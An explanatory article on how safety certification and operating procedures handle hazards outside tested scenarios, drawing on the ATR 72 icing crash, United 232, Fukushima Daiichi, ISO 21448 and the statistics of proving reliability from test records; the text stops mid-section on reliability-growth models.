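# How safety certification and operating procedures handle hazards outside their tested scenarios

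## Certificates, procedures and the scenarios they cover

In safety certification, a regulator, or a body acting for one, decides whether a product meets written requirements for stated uses. Airliners, nuclear reactors, cars, medical devices and buildings all go through some form of it. The people who run these systems follow operating procedures, which are written steps for normal operation, faults and emergencies. Both the requirements and the procedures start from a list of anticipated situations, and no such list covers everything that can happen in years of use. For example, aircraft designers work from listed gusts, engine failures and icing clouds, and reactor designers work from listed pipe breaks and earthquakes.

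A few terms recur across these industries. A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, such as ice on a wing. A scenario is a specified sequence of conditions and events that engineers use to design, analyse or test a system, for example a lorry braking hard in front of a car on a wet motorway. ISO 21448, a road-vehicle standard (ISO, 2022), defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm. Residual risk is the risk that remains after all safety measures, such as the risk that a car with automatic emergency braking will still hit a pedestrian.

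A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A robotaxi company might write one for carrying passengers in a single city at up to 50 km/h. The stated use is part of the usual definition, which *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) traces to the standard Def Stan 00-56. That standard limits the argument to "a given application in a given operating environment".

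The design basis is the set of events and loads that a plant or machine must withstand to be approved. For a coastal reactor, it might include a flood six metres above normal sea level. An event that is more severe than those in the design basis, or that was left out of it, is called a beyond-design-basis event. The equivalent for automated vehicles is the operational design domain, which is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which the system is meant to work, such as dry motorways in daylight below 60 km/h. A vehicle that cannot continue its trip should move to a minimal risk condition, which usually means stopping.

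### What a certificate states

Aviation law is unusually explicit about what an approval contains, and it ties each certificate to a particular design, set of requirements and conditions of use. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2021), a US type certificate, which approves an aircraft design, includes the design, its operating limitations, a data sheet, the regulations for which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) records compliance, and any other conditions. The British rule, CAA's *21.A.41 Type-certificate*, adds the instructions for keeping the aircraft airworthy.

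Before issuing a type certificate, the FAA must find that the design meets the applicable requirements, or that something else compensates for any shortfall and provides an equivalent level of safety. It must also find that no feature makes the aircraft unsafe for its category. That last finding is open-ended, so a type certificate is more than a list of passed tests. But the finding rests on a finite set of drawings, calculations, test reports and flights. The flights that check reliability must total at least 150 hours, or 300 if the aircraft has a new type of turbine engine. In service, twenty airliners flying eight hours each exceed 150 hours in a day.

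A certificate is not a finding that the requirements cover every hazard, or that the aircraft is safe outside its operating limitations. It also reflects what was known at a particular date, because the applicant normally has to meet the rules in force on the day of application. The certificate then stays valid until someone surrenders, suspends or revokes it, unless the FAA sets an end date. If a design has a novel feature that the rules do not adequately address, the FAA can write special conditions for it, but only if somebody has noticed the gap.

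### One approval, from hazard to procedure

The icing approval of the ATR 72, a propeller-driven regional airliner, shows how a boundary set at the first step still applies at the last. The case is well documented because of a crash, which the FAA's *Avions de Transport Regional 72-212* reconstructs.

The hazard was ice, which disrupts the flow of air over a wing. Long before the ATR 72, regulators had defined an "envelope" of icing conditions that a manufacturer must consider, in Appendix C of the US rules for large aircraft. The aircraft had to operate safely in those conditions. The envelope left out freezing drizzle and freezing rain because researchers knew very little about unusually large supercooled drops when they did the work behind it.

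The ATR 72's ice protection followed from the requirement. Rubber boots along the front edges of its wings inflate and crack the ice so that the airstream carries it off. Designers typically decide how far back such protection should extend by calculating where droplets of 40 microns (thousandths of a millimetre) will strike. Drops above 50 microns are heavier and tend to strike further back. ATR then flew the aircraft in natural icing and with artificial ice shapes attached, and the authorities approved it for the icing conditions defined in Appendix C. Each step was reasonable given the one before, but none gave anyone a reason to check for ice behind the boots.

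On October 31, 1994, American Eagle Flight 4184, an ATR 72, was holding in freezing drizzle before its approach to Chicago when ice formed behind the inflatable de-icing boots on its wings. Inflating the boots removed the front part of the ice but left a ridge behind them, which made the airflow separate ahead of the ailerons, the hinged surfaces that roll the aircraft. Because the ATR 72's ailerons have no hydraulic assistance, the separated airflow was able to deflect them without any command. The aircraft crashed, killing all 68 people aboard.

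Operating limits and procedures are supposed to keep an aircraft within the conditions it was approved for, but before the crash of Flight 4184, crews had no information on how to recognize icing too severe for the aircraft or what to do about it. After the crash, the FAA ordered both for aircraft with similar controls and de-icing boots. Pilots were to look for ice behind the protected part of the wing, leave the area if they saw it, and keep the autopilot off, because it can mask changes in the feel of the controls. The orders also banned extending the flaps during long periods in icing. Flight 4184's crew had flown a holding pattern with flaps at 15 degrees, a setting that had no approved procedure and may let ice form further back on the wing.

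The investigators disagreed about where the failure lay. In findings posted online as NTSB (2022), the US National Transportation Safety Board called certification under the Appendix C envelope inadequate. It argued that no aircraft should be approved for icing worse than that in its certification tests unless the manufacturer can show safety some other way. The French investigators, in BEA (2022), stressed that the crew had flown for a long time well beyond the certified envelope. These findings can both be true because, as Koopman and Widen observe, traditional definitions of safety cover only the approved conditions and often rely on a human operator, such as a pilot, to stay within them. The pilot must therefore be able to recognise when the aircraft is leaving those conditions.

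A final rule of November 2014, reproduced in FAA (2022), added large-drop icing to the certification requirements twenty years after the crash. Testing against it remains difficult. *Research Needs for Appendix O Supercooled Large Drop Icing*, a paper from the US aerospace industry association (AIA), describes simulation of the larger drop sizes as still insufficient. Manufacturers have an interest in lighter requirements, but they make the specific technical complaint that the poorly simulated drops are the ones specialists believe form critical ice shapes.

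### Hazards that arise without a fault

The Flight 4184 accident did not require any component to fail. The boots removed ice from the area they covered. ISO 21448 addresses this sort of hazard in road vehicles, which it calls "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), while a companion standard, ISO 26262, covers electrical and electronic faults. In an example from ISO's text, an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle and brakes on the motorway. Every component is working, but the system's perception is not good enough, and the sign and its surroundings supply the triggering condition. In other cases the specification is at fault, for example because it omits an uncommon sign.

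The standard sorts scenarios by whether the developers know about them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. The examples below apply this to emergency braking.

| Area | Example | What developers do |
|---|---|---|
| Known safe | A car ahead brakes on a dry road and the system stops in time | Check that it stays safe after changes |
| Known unsafe | The system mistakes a familiar type of overhead sign for a vehicle | Assess the risk, then change or restrict the function |
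| Unknown unsafe | A reflection that nobody has recorded would set off the brakes | Search for such cases and estimate the risk that remains |
| Unknown safe | The system would cope with an odd trailer that nobody has tried | Discover some of these cases in the same search |

Development is meant to reduce both known and unknown unsafe scenarios. Analysis and exploratory testing turn unknown scenarios into known ones. Developers then redesign the system to make known unsafe scenarios safe, or restrict its use to avoid them. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) sets out the order of work. Developers first specify the system, identify hazardous behaviour and decide how much residual risk is acceptable. They then look for weaknesses and triggering conditions, and return to the specification if the function needs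 changing. After that, they test known scenarios and look for unknown ones. Finally, they argue for release and plan how to monitor vehicles in use.

The standard's worked example sets the acceptable rate of unwanted emergency braking by comparison with human drivers. It divides the distance *M* that all vehicles travel in a year by the number *A* of rear-end collisions to get the average distance between collisions, *B = M/A*. With invented figures of 600 billion kilometres and 200,000 collisions, *B* is 3 million kilometres, so the system should brake without cause no more than once in that distance. The comparison is strict because most needless braking will not cause a crash, but also generous because emergency braking cannot prevent every rear-end collision counted in *A*.

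This gives developers something to measure even when they cannot name the scenarios that worry them. They can count how often the vehicle brakes needlessly over a long distance, whatever the cause. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) describes the explicit treatment of unknown unsafe scenarios as the novel part of the standard, and says it suits machine learning well because a system will meet situations absent from its training data.

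*Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024) notes that the size of each of the four areas represents the number of scenarios in it, not their risk. Fixing one common scenario that kills may improve safety more than fixing a hundred rare ones that end in a scraped bumper. According to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), the standard offers 16 methods for evaluating residual risk but no way to measure how large the hazardous set is. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that if triggering events have a "heavy tail", with a great many kinds that are each very rare, finding enough of them before release may cost more than any developer can afford.

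### Why the list must be finite

Developers cannot test every combination of conditions a vehicle might meet. If 20 factors matter, such as rain, light, speed and the type of vehicle ahead, and each takes only 5 values, there are 5^20, or about 9.5 × 10^13, combinations. Testing them all at one per second would take roughly three million years, and each additional factor with 5 values would multiply that time by five.

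Engineers therefore test a subset of the combinations. They often choose one that covers every pair of values, so that heavy rain occurs at least once with darkness, at least once with high speed, and so on. Two factors with five values each have 25 pairs of values, and each test can include only one of them, so the programme needs at least 25 tests. With 20 such factors the minimum is somewhat higher, because 25 tests can cover all pairs for at most six factors. This is still far fewer tests than covering every combination would take, and it works well if hazards come from one factor or from two together.

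Pairwise testing doesn't guarantee coverage of hazards that depend on three factors. Any three factors have 125 combinations of values, and 25 tests can include at most 25 of them. A system that fails only in heavy rain, in darkness, behind a white lorry may therefore pass all 25 tests. Coverage calculations also don't account for factors missing from the table. Koopman and Widen describe a robotaxi that was following an articulated bus, tracked the front half, ignored the back half and drove into it. A table could have listed "bus" as a vehicle type without including whether the bus bends in the middle.

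Simon Burton, then responsible for vehicle systems safety at Bosch, says in the University of York's *Bounding the open context* (2020) that engineers have to derive a finite set of requirements from an environment that nobody can fully specify, partly because it keeps changing. He suggests starting with a restricted set of scenarios and widening it as confidence grows. But a car that may drive itself only in good light must keep measuring the light and hand control back to its driver more often, and each handover is itself risky.

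### Three kinds of untested case

Cases go untested for different reasons. Engineers may judge a case too unlikely to test. They may model it wrongly, and so analyze or test something milder than the real event. Or nobody may have thought of it.

In July 1989 the tail engine of United Airlines Flight 232, a DC-10, burst in flight, and fragments disabled all three hydraulic systems that moved the flight controls. The crew steered with the thrust of the two remaining engines and reached the airport at Sioux City, where 111 of the 296 people aboard died in the crash landing. The DC-10 had no checklist for a total loss of hydraulics, according to *30 Years Ago Today* (2019) from ALPA, the pilots' union. The title of the captain's account, *United 232* (Haynes, 1991), includes the phrase "One-in-a-Billion". Such a figure is easy to calculate by assuming that the systems fail independently. If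 each of three systems failed on one flight in a thousand, all three would fail together on one flight in a billion.

The modelling went wrong because the three hydraulic systems were not independent. An engine burst was a known hazard. FAA's *McDonnell Douglas D-10* records that a special condition of January 1970 required design features to minimise the damage from one, and that the manufacturer's response assessed the hydraulics. But there was no formal guidance then on protecting against engine debris. The hydraulic lines ran close together in the tail, and the fragments spread more widely and with more energy than the design allowed for. A single burst could therefore disable all three systems, and multiplying their separate failure rates gave no useful estimate of that risk.

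Of these cases, the ATR 72 accident comes closest to being unforeseen, but only part of it was. The BEA found that the investigators, the manufacturer and the regulators had looked into earlier icing incidents but had all failed to anticipate how ice could reverse the forces on the ailerons. That mechanism was discovered only in tests after the crash. Freezing drizzle itself was a known hazard. The ATR 42, a shorter version of the same aircraft, had been involved in five incidents in severe icing since 1988, and the FAA and the NTSB disagreed over whether these made the accident foreseeable. The NTSB also concluded that the accident might not have happened if the FAA had acted more positively on icing recommendations the NTSB sent it in 1981.

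## How hazards are put on the list or left off it

Nuclear regulators have an explicit procedure for choosing a design basis, so it is possible to see at which step a hazard drops out.

### Choosing the events

Designers begin with initiating events, such as a broken coolant pipe or the loss of the connection to the grid, and group them by how often they expect each one. Nourbakhsh's *Dealing with Beyond-Design-Basis Accidents in Nuclear Safety Decisions* describes the groups that US regulators use. An "anticipated operational occurrence" will probably happen at least once in a plant's life, and the reactor must survive it without fuel damage. A design-basis accident is unlikely to happen at any given plant. Regulators accept some fuel damage in such an accident, but the consequences outside the site must stay within limits. A severe accident involves several failures and may melt the core.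 Designers have usually left severe accidents out of the safety reports that support a licence, and regulators have mostly tried to make them less likely rather than prepare for them.

Frequencies mark the boundaries between these groups. *Strategies for Nuclear Structures Under DEC, BDBA and Unforeseen Events* (Liu, 2025) takes them from joint US and Canadian guidance of the same year. Design-basis accidents have a frequency between 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000 per reactor per year. More frequent events are anticipated occurrences, and rarer ones are beyond the design basis. According to Nourbakhsh, US practice has also treated 1 in a million per year as the lower limit for a "credible" event.

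If designers apply a cut-off to each accident sequence separately, the risks from the excluded sequences can add up. If they exclude 100 sequences, each with a frequency of 1 in 2 million per year, the plant still has about a 1 in 20,000 chance each year of having one of those accidents. In 2007 the committee that advises the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) on reactor safety raised a similar concern, and preferred limits on the total risk of all accidents to limits on individual sequences.

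A cut-off also doesn't help with events that nobody has identified. Kiyoshi Kurokawa, who chaired the Japanese parliament's inquiry into the Fukushima accident, made this point to the committee for the US National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident for Improving Safety* (2014). He thought the main problem was recognising events that are not rare at all, rather than estimating how often rare ones occur.

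Within each group of hazards, designers analyse a few demanding cases to represent the rest. For instance, the sudden break of a reactor's largest coolant pipe can represent smaller breaks. This works if smaller breaks are easier to handle in every respect, but operators may find a slow leak harder to recognise, as they did at Three Mile Island in 1979.

Designers then apply the single-failure criterion. They assume that any one component of the safety systems fails in addition to the initiating event, and they show that the plant would remain safe. A plant that needs one emergency diesel generator will therefore have at least two. The criterion protects well against independent breakdowns, but it does not cover two failures at once or a single event that disables both generators, the way one engine burst disabled all three hydraulic systems on the DC-10.

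US designers start from the most severe natural event "historically reported for the site and surrounding area" and add a margin because old records are inaccurate, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Fukushima Appendix A*. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* reports that engineers in many countries worked this way in the 1960s and 1970s. For earthquakes, they took the largest on record in the region, increased its size, and assumed it would happen at the closest possible point to the site. Studies in the 1990s estimated how often earthquakes as strong as these design earthquakes would occur. The estimates ranged from once in 1,000 years to once in 100,000 years, so plants that followed much the same rule had very different levels of protection.

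This approach can miss any event whose average interval is longer than the period the records cover. If a very large tsunami strikes a coast once in 1,000 years on average, and written records go back 400 years, there is about a 67% chance (0.999^400) that the records contain no such wave. Yet a plant that operates there for 40 years has about a 4% chance of being hit by one. A margin helps only if it is large enough to cover the difference between the largest recorded wave and the unrecorded one.

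### Searching for hazards

Engineers have several systematic ways to look for hazards. One is failure-mode and effects analysis, in which they ask how each component could fail and what would follow. This method is good at finding single weak points, such as a valve whose failure would stop all cooling, but less good at finding combinations of failures, because analysts usually consider one failure at a time.

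To build a fault tree, analysts start with an unwanted outcome, such as the loss of core cooling, and work backwards to the combinations of failures that could produce it. If cooling stops only when pumps A and B both fail, the tree shows both failures, and analysts can estimate the probability that they happen together. But if one flood could stop both pumps, analysts must know this and enter the flood as a shared cause, or the estimate will be far too low.

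Probabilistic risk assessment combines many such trees with estimates of how often accidents start and what their consequences would be. It covers far more combinations of failures than the single-failure criterion and can find weaknesses that a design-basis review misses. The National Research Council recommends wider use of it, but notes that the results depend on experts recognising every relevant hazard. Existing assessments also handled human error poorly and generally treated each reactor on a site as if it stood alone. Nourbakhsh adds that analysts have no way to model the influence of organisational performance.

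Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, examines how a process is controlled rather than how its components fail. Analysts diagram the people and devices that control the process, the commands they give and the information they receive. For each command, analysts ask when it would be dangerous to give it, to withhold it, to give it too early or too late, or to stop it too soon. They then ask what could lead an operator or a control circuit to act that way. For example, operators might leave a cooling valve closed because they believe it is open. STPA can therefore find hazards that arise even when every component works as designed. It also lets analysts identify a dangerous state without first naming the flood or fire that would cause it. However, they can find only the hazards that follow from the losses and controls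 in their model, and the method gives no probabilities.

### Fukushima Daiichi: the design tsunami

The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) built the six reactors of the Fukushima Daiichi plant on Japan's Pacific coast, where the natural ground was 30 to 35 metres above sea level. It lowered the ground to 10 metres above sea level for Units 1 to 4 and 13 metres for Units 5 and 6. The IAEA concludes that the main reason was probably the cost of pumping seawater up to cool the plant. TEPCO also wanted to reach firm rock for the foundations. Recent historical records suggested no flood risk at that level.

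The heights below come from the *Executive Summary of the Interim Report* (2011) by the Japanese government's inquiry, the Investigation Committee on the Accident at the Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations.

| Date | Tsunami height | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1966–1972 | 3.1 m | Highest wave at Onahama port, 40 km to the south, after the 1960 earthquake in Chile |
| 2002 | 5.7 m, later 6.1 m | Method from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers, using historical tsunamis |
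| 2008 | Over 9 m | Researchers' model of the Jogan tsunami of the year 869 |
| 2008 | Over 15 m | Model of a tsunami source off Sanriku, moved south to the sea off Fukushima |
| March 11, 2011 | Over 15 m | The actual tsunami |

The civil engineers' method used tsunamis with fairly reliable records and left out prehistoric ones. The society's document did not mention the method's limits. The choice of records can make a large difference. Liu uses tsunami heights from 1704 to 1933, described as from the vicinity of the plant, and gets an average of 22.8 metres, seven times the original design height. That average is a doubtful guide to this particular site because the shape of the coast strongly affects how high a tsunami rises. But it does show that engineers have to decide which records count before they can identify the "worst recorded event".

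TEPCO took no concrete protective measures in response to its 2008 tsunami estimates. It regarded the estimate above 15 metres as hypothetical because no such tsunami source was known off Fukushima and its staff had moved one there from about 200 km further north. It considered the estimate above 9 metres unreliable because the researchers had not finalised their model.

Before 2011, Japanese scientists did not consider a magnitude 9 earthquake off Fukushima credible, according to the IAEA, although earthquakes at least that large had struck similar geological settings elsewhere within a few decades. But TEPCO had better information about what a large wave would do to the plant. *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (National Diet of Japan, 2012) found that TEPCO and the regulators had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level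 of the site could cut off all electricity. They also knew that a wave higher than the civil engineers' estimate could disable the seawater pumps and lead to core damage. Even the lower of the two 2008 estimates was therefore a reason to act.

No Japanese rule required a comprehensive reassessment of a plant's natural hazards as knowledge improved. The nuclear regulator received new tsunami calculations from TEPCO in 2009 and again in March 2011, but did not ask for any construction work. It had also told operators that they did not need to consider a station blackout, which is the loss of all alternating-current (AC) power, because the probability was small. The regulator then asked the operators to write the justification for leaving this hazard out.

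### The flood and the loss of power

The earthquake cut the plant's external power on the afternoon of March 11. The three operating reactors, Units 1 to 3, shut down automatically, and emergency diesel generators started. A reactor's fuel keeps giving off heat after shutdown, so it still needs cooling. About 50 minutes after the earthquake, the tsunami flooded the site and destroyed generators, seawater pumps and electrical wiring.

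The plant had several kinds of backup, but the flood reached nearly all of them. Units 1, 2 and 4 lost both the AC power that drives motors and pumps and the direct-current (DC) battery power that runs instruments and control circuits. Unit 3 lost its AC power at once and its batteries before dawn on March 13. Unit 5 also lost all AC power, while a single air-cooled diesel generator at Unit 6 survived.

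The parliamentary inquiry argued that the earthquake may also have damaged safety equipment, and that TEPCO had ruled this out too quickly. Japan's new regulator, the Nuclear Regulation Authority, later examined part of this claim and concluded that tsunami flooding disabled one of Unit 1's two emergency power systems. The IAEA found no indication that the shaking had affected the plant's main safety features.

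Unit 1 had an isolation condenser, which cools the reactor by condensing its steam and can work without pumps as long as it has water and its valves are open. When the condenser's control circuits lost DC power, they closed the valves as a fail-safe. That is sensible if a pipe has burst, but at Unit 1 it shut off the cooling. At Unit 2, power failed in a slightly different order, which left the valves of a different cooling system open, and that system ran for many hours. The National Research Council calls this a race condition, because the outcome depended on whether the circuits closed the valves before the valve motors lost power. Operators at Unit 1 could not see the valves' position. They and the emergency centres at the plant and in Tokyo assumed for a time that the condenser was working, which delayed other attempts to cool the reactor. STPA looks for this kind of control problem.

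Before the Fukushima accident, Japan's preparations for severe accidents covered causes inside the plant, such as mechanical failure and human error, but not earthquakes or tsunamis. TEPCO's severe accident guidelines did not cover a complete loss of power. Neither did the American guidelines of the time, according to the National Research Council. The government inquiry found that TEPCO had no manuals for restoring instruments and power or for venting the containment in such a situation, and had not trained staff or stocked equipment for it. During the accident, workers trying to vent a reactor used flashlights and an instruction manual with parts of its diagrams missing.

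Operators at Unit 3, which still had battery power, worried that a cooling system was injecting too little water. They switched it off at 2:42 a.m. on March 13 without making sure that anything could replace it. They then failed to lower the reactor pressure enough for other pumps to work, and no water went in until 9:25 a.m. At Fukushima Daini, a nearby TEPCO plant hit by the same tsunami, staff had better working conditions and generally checked that an alternative worked before they switched to it. *Wrap-up and Recommendations*, by the Investigation Committee on the Accident at the Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations, quotes a Daini employee who told the inquiry that "such preparatory actions are the very natural thing to do".

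The fuel melted in Units 1, 2 and 3 at Fukushima, hydrogen exploded in three reactor buildings, and about 150,000 people evacuated. Few of these events were new to specialists, and the National Research Council agreed that the accident "was not a technical surprise". In 1981 researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory had studied an unchecked station blackout at Browns Ferry, a US plant with similar reactors. They found that neither training nor emergency procedures had prepared operators for one, and that instruments would become useless or unreliable once DC power was lost and core damage began.

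### Provisions for events beyond the list

Nuclear engineers have always relied on more than the list. They also use defence in depth, which provides several independent levels of protection so that if one fails, another remains. The first level keeps normal operation reliable, the second returns the plant to a safe state after a disturbance, and the third uses safety systems to control accidents. The fourth limits severe accidents, and the fifth is the emergency response outside the plant.

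Defence in depth compensates for errors in the list only if its levels do not share a weakness. The IAEA found that the flood at Fukushima Daiichi caused failures in the first three levels at the same time, and the equipment for the fourth was not available when operators needed it. The fifth level, emergency response, had a similar problem. The local response centre, about 5 km from the plant, had no filters against radioactive air. Its planners had not assumed that an earthquake and a nuclear accident would happen together, and its staff had to leave.

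Safety margins also protect against events slightly worse than the design basis. By Liu's figures, the shaking at Fukushima Daiichi peaked at 0.56 g, about 22% above the design value of 0.46 g. The IAEA reports no sign that the earthquake seriously damaged the main safety features, and it credits conservative earthquake design. The plant had no comparable margin for flooding.

Flooding is also prone to cliff-edge effects, in which a small increase in severity makes the outcome much worse. A wave that stops just below a plant's ground floor may do little damage to the equipment inside, but a slightly higher one can flood every electrical room. At the Onagawa plant, further up the coast, the tsunami reached about 13 metres, just below the ground level of 13.8 metres, according to ANS's *Fukushima Appendix E*. The plant's operating reactors shut down safely.

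After the Fukushima accident, the European Union organised "stress tests" of its nuclear plants. Operators estimated how far an earthquake or flood would have to exceed the design basis before the plant lost essential safety functions. They also examined the loss of electrical power and cooling, whatever the cause. National regulators reviewed the results, and experts from other countries then reviewed the regulators' reports.

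European regulators also adopted requirements for design extension conditions, which are events beyond the design basis that a plant's owner must still analyse. WENRA's *Guidance Document Issue F* (2014), from the association of Western European nuclear regulators, divides them into two categories. In category A the aim is to prevent severe fuel damage. In category B analysts assume that severe damage has happened and look for ways to limit the release of radioactive material.

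The analysis is less strict than for design-basis accidents. Analysts may use realistic rather than pessimistic assumptions, and they do not have to add a single failure to every case. They then identify "reasonably practicable" improvements by weighing the effort against the reduction in risk. According to WENRA, analysts who always choose the worst imaginable case might conclude that nothing practicable would help, and so miss an improvement that would help in a less extreme case.

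In 2012, the NRC ordered US plants to prepare to cope indefinitely without permanent electrical power. The industry responded with a programme called FLEX, which combines installed equipment with portable pumps and generators and shares further equipment through regional centres. In August 2019 the NRC wrote the requirements into a general regulation, 10 CFR 50.155, "Mitigation of beyond design basis events". NRC's *Section 7. Fukushima Issues*, last updated in March 2026, says that the regulation applies to both applicants for reactor licences and existing holders, and sets requirements for documenting changes. Plants in other countries took similar steps. IAEA's *Implementation and Effectiveness of Actions Taken at Nuclear Power Plants* (2020) covers protected storage for mobile equipment, extra batteries, ways to refuel portable generators and shared support centres.

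### How far these provisions cover the unforeseen

Portable equipment can help in accidents whose causes its planners did not have in mind, and US preparations from before Fukushima offer some evidence of this. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, US plants prepared guidelines for using portable pumps and generators if a fire or explosion destroyed a large area of the plant. The Japanese parliamentary inquiry concluded that the Fukushima accident might have been preventable if Japan's regulator had passed these measures on and TEPCO had adopted them. The National Research Council thought US operators might have used the equipment to prevent or delay fuel damage, but that it was "not at all clear" they could have prevented the damage in an accident this severe.

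A portable pump works the same way whether a flood, a fire or a solar storm has cut the power, but whether it can deliver water depends on the condition of the plant. At Fukushima Daiichi, fire engines could push water into the reactors only after operators had lowered the pressure inside, which was difficult without electricity. Even then, some of the water flowed through open valves into a storage tank.

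FLEX had similar dependencies when the National Research Council reviewed it in 2014. The basic plan for the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania assumed that the installed batteries would survive and that portable generators would only need to recharge them. Industry guidance included ways to run some cooling and read some instruments without DC power. But if a plant loses both AC and DC power, its operators may have only a few hours to restore cooling, and connecting replacement batteries could take too long. If the core has already begun to melt, radiation may keep workers away from the points where they must attach hoses and cables.

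Design extension conditions more plainly extend the list. WENRA calls its 13-entry starting list for category A "non-exhaustive". Owners must adapt it to their own plant and site, and may then exclude events that they can show, "with a high degree of confidence", to be extremely unlikely. This test is demanding because owners must account for uncertainty and cannot rely on a numerical cut-off alone, but it applies only to events that someone has already identified.

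Some entries describe a cause, such as an earthquake or flood worse than the design basis. Others describe a lost function, such as several days without AC power or the loss of the main means of releasing heat to the environment. The second kind is more useful against unforeseen events, because a plant that can withstand days without power is better prepared for any event that cuts the power, including one nobody has predicted. This does not help if the event also damages something the analysts assumed would work. Liu argues that the relaxed criteria for design extension conditions are not sufficient for unforeseen events, which have no lower limit on their frequency.

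The reassessments after the accident were similarly limited. The NRC asked US plants to re-evaluate earthquakes and floods using current information. The National Research Council called this important but noted that it was a one-time effort covering two hazards. It wanted a broader examination that included, for example, solar storms that could disable the grid around several plants at once. It also called regulation based on design-basis accidents "clearly inadequate" for preventing core melts and limiting their consequences.

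Cost can also keep a known hazard from leading to a change. If a US plant already meets the legal standard of adequate protection, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) generally weighs the benefits of a further improvement against its cost. An analysis for Peach Bottom found that filters on containment vents would cost more than they were worth. The likely cost of the Fukushima accident was about 33 times the analysis's estimate for an accident at Peach Bottom. The National Research Council took this ratio as a sign of how sensitive such results are to their assumptions, and suggested that the NRC's estimates left out some costs of a severe accident. The ratio does not prove that the filters were worth buying, because the two sites differ.

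The Council therefore recommended that plants also prepare people to improvise. It uses "ad hoc" for responses that staff have not planned or practised, such as connecting car batteries to dead instruments at Fukushima Daiichi. To improvise, operators need to understand how the plant works, because they have no written steps to follow. The Council wanted training in reasoning from missing or misleading readings, in how control systems behave when power fails, and in using all the equipment on site, including items not classed as safety equipment. It meant this training to supplement prepared procedures and decision aids, which it generally preferred because people make more mistakes under stress and time pressure.

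## What passed tests show about untested conditions

A passed test directly shows only that a system worked on that occasion. To conclude anything about other occasions, engineers have to treat the test as a sample of future use. That is often reasonable for a long trial run or a service record, but less so for set tests such as the ATR 72's flights in icing, because engineers choose the test conditions deliberately.

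### The rule of three

Suppose that a system has the same unknown probability *p* of failing in every trial, and that the trials are independent. The chance that it completes *n* trials without failing is then (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which such a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper bound on *p* is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. After 300 trials without a failure, the bound is about 1%, and after 3,000 it is about 0.1%. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) use both figures in their tables for software engineers in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*.

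Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects. If none of 1,000 patients in a drug trial has liver failure, the true risk could still be about 3 in 1,000. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule for samples of more than 30 people and warns that "no events" does not mean a drug is harmless. It also advises reviewers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm.

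The 95% means that if the true failure rate were higher than the bound, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%, as *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains. The figure is easy to misread as the probability that the true failure rate lies below the bound.

The rule applies to future use only if the system has had enough exposure for the failure rate in question, that use resembles the test, the system stays unchanged, and nobody has tuned it to the test.

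### Enough exposure

Kalra and Paddock applied this calculation to automated cars in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report. Road crashes in the United States killed 32,719 people in 2013, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that automated cars have a lower death rate, a company would have to drive them about 275 million miles (3/0.0000000109) without a death. This would take a fleet of 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 mph.

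Good cars could easily fail a test that requires them to cover 275 million miles without a death. Their chance of passing would be 5% if they were exactly as safe as human drivers, about 22% if they were twice as safe, and 74% if they were ten times as safe. Estimating their death rate to within 20%, rather than just showing that it is below a limit, would take about 8.8 billion miles.

Less driving is needed to show a lower rate of less severe outcomes, because they are more common. Human drivers have 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show a lower rate. But this is a theoretical minimum, because real cars will have some crashes and injuries during testing. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not provide enough evidence of safety for either deaths or injuries. Waymo's driverless fleet has since driven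 on the order of 275 million miles in service, and a later section covers its crash record.

Aircraft and other life-critical systems often have far stricter targets. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA consider a flight computer that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A computer that just met this target would fail about once in 10 billion hours, or more than a million years. Engineers testing 10,000 copies at once should expect to wait 114 years for the first failure, and one failure is too few for a good estimate of the rate. Butler and Finelli added that budgets rarely allowed more than ten copies.

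Such targets are strict because fleets are large and each aircraft has several critical systems. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) note in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that, at a rate of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

### Why debugging records do not fill the gap

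The failure rate usually falls during testing as developers find and fix faults. A reliability-growth model fits a curve to that fall and extends it to estimate the rate after the latest fix. If the curve could reach one failure per billion hours, developers would not need to observe billions of hours without a failure.

Butler and Finelli fitted curves to data from an earlier experiment on six programs. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to 0.08% over six successive versions. The fitted curve implied that each further fix would divide the failure rate by about four. A flight computer that handles ten inputs a second handles 360,000 in ten hours, so keeping the chance of failure over that time to about one in a billion requires a rate of about 2.8 × 10^-15 per input. According to the curve, developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach that rate.

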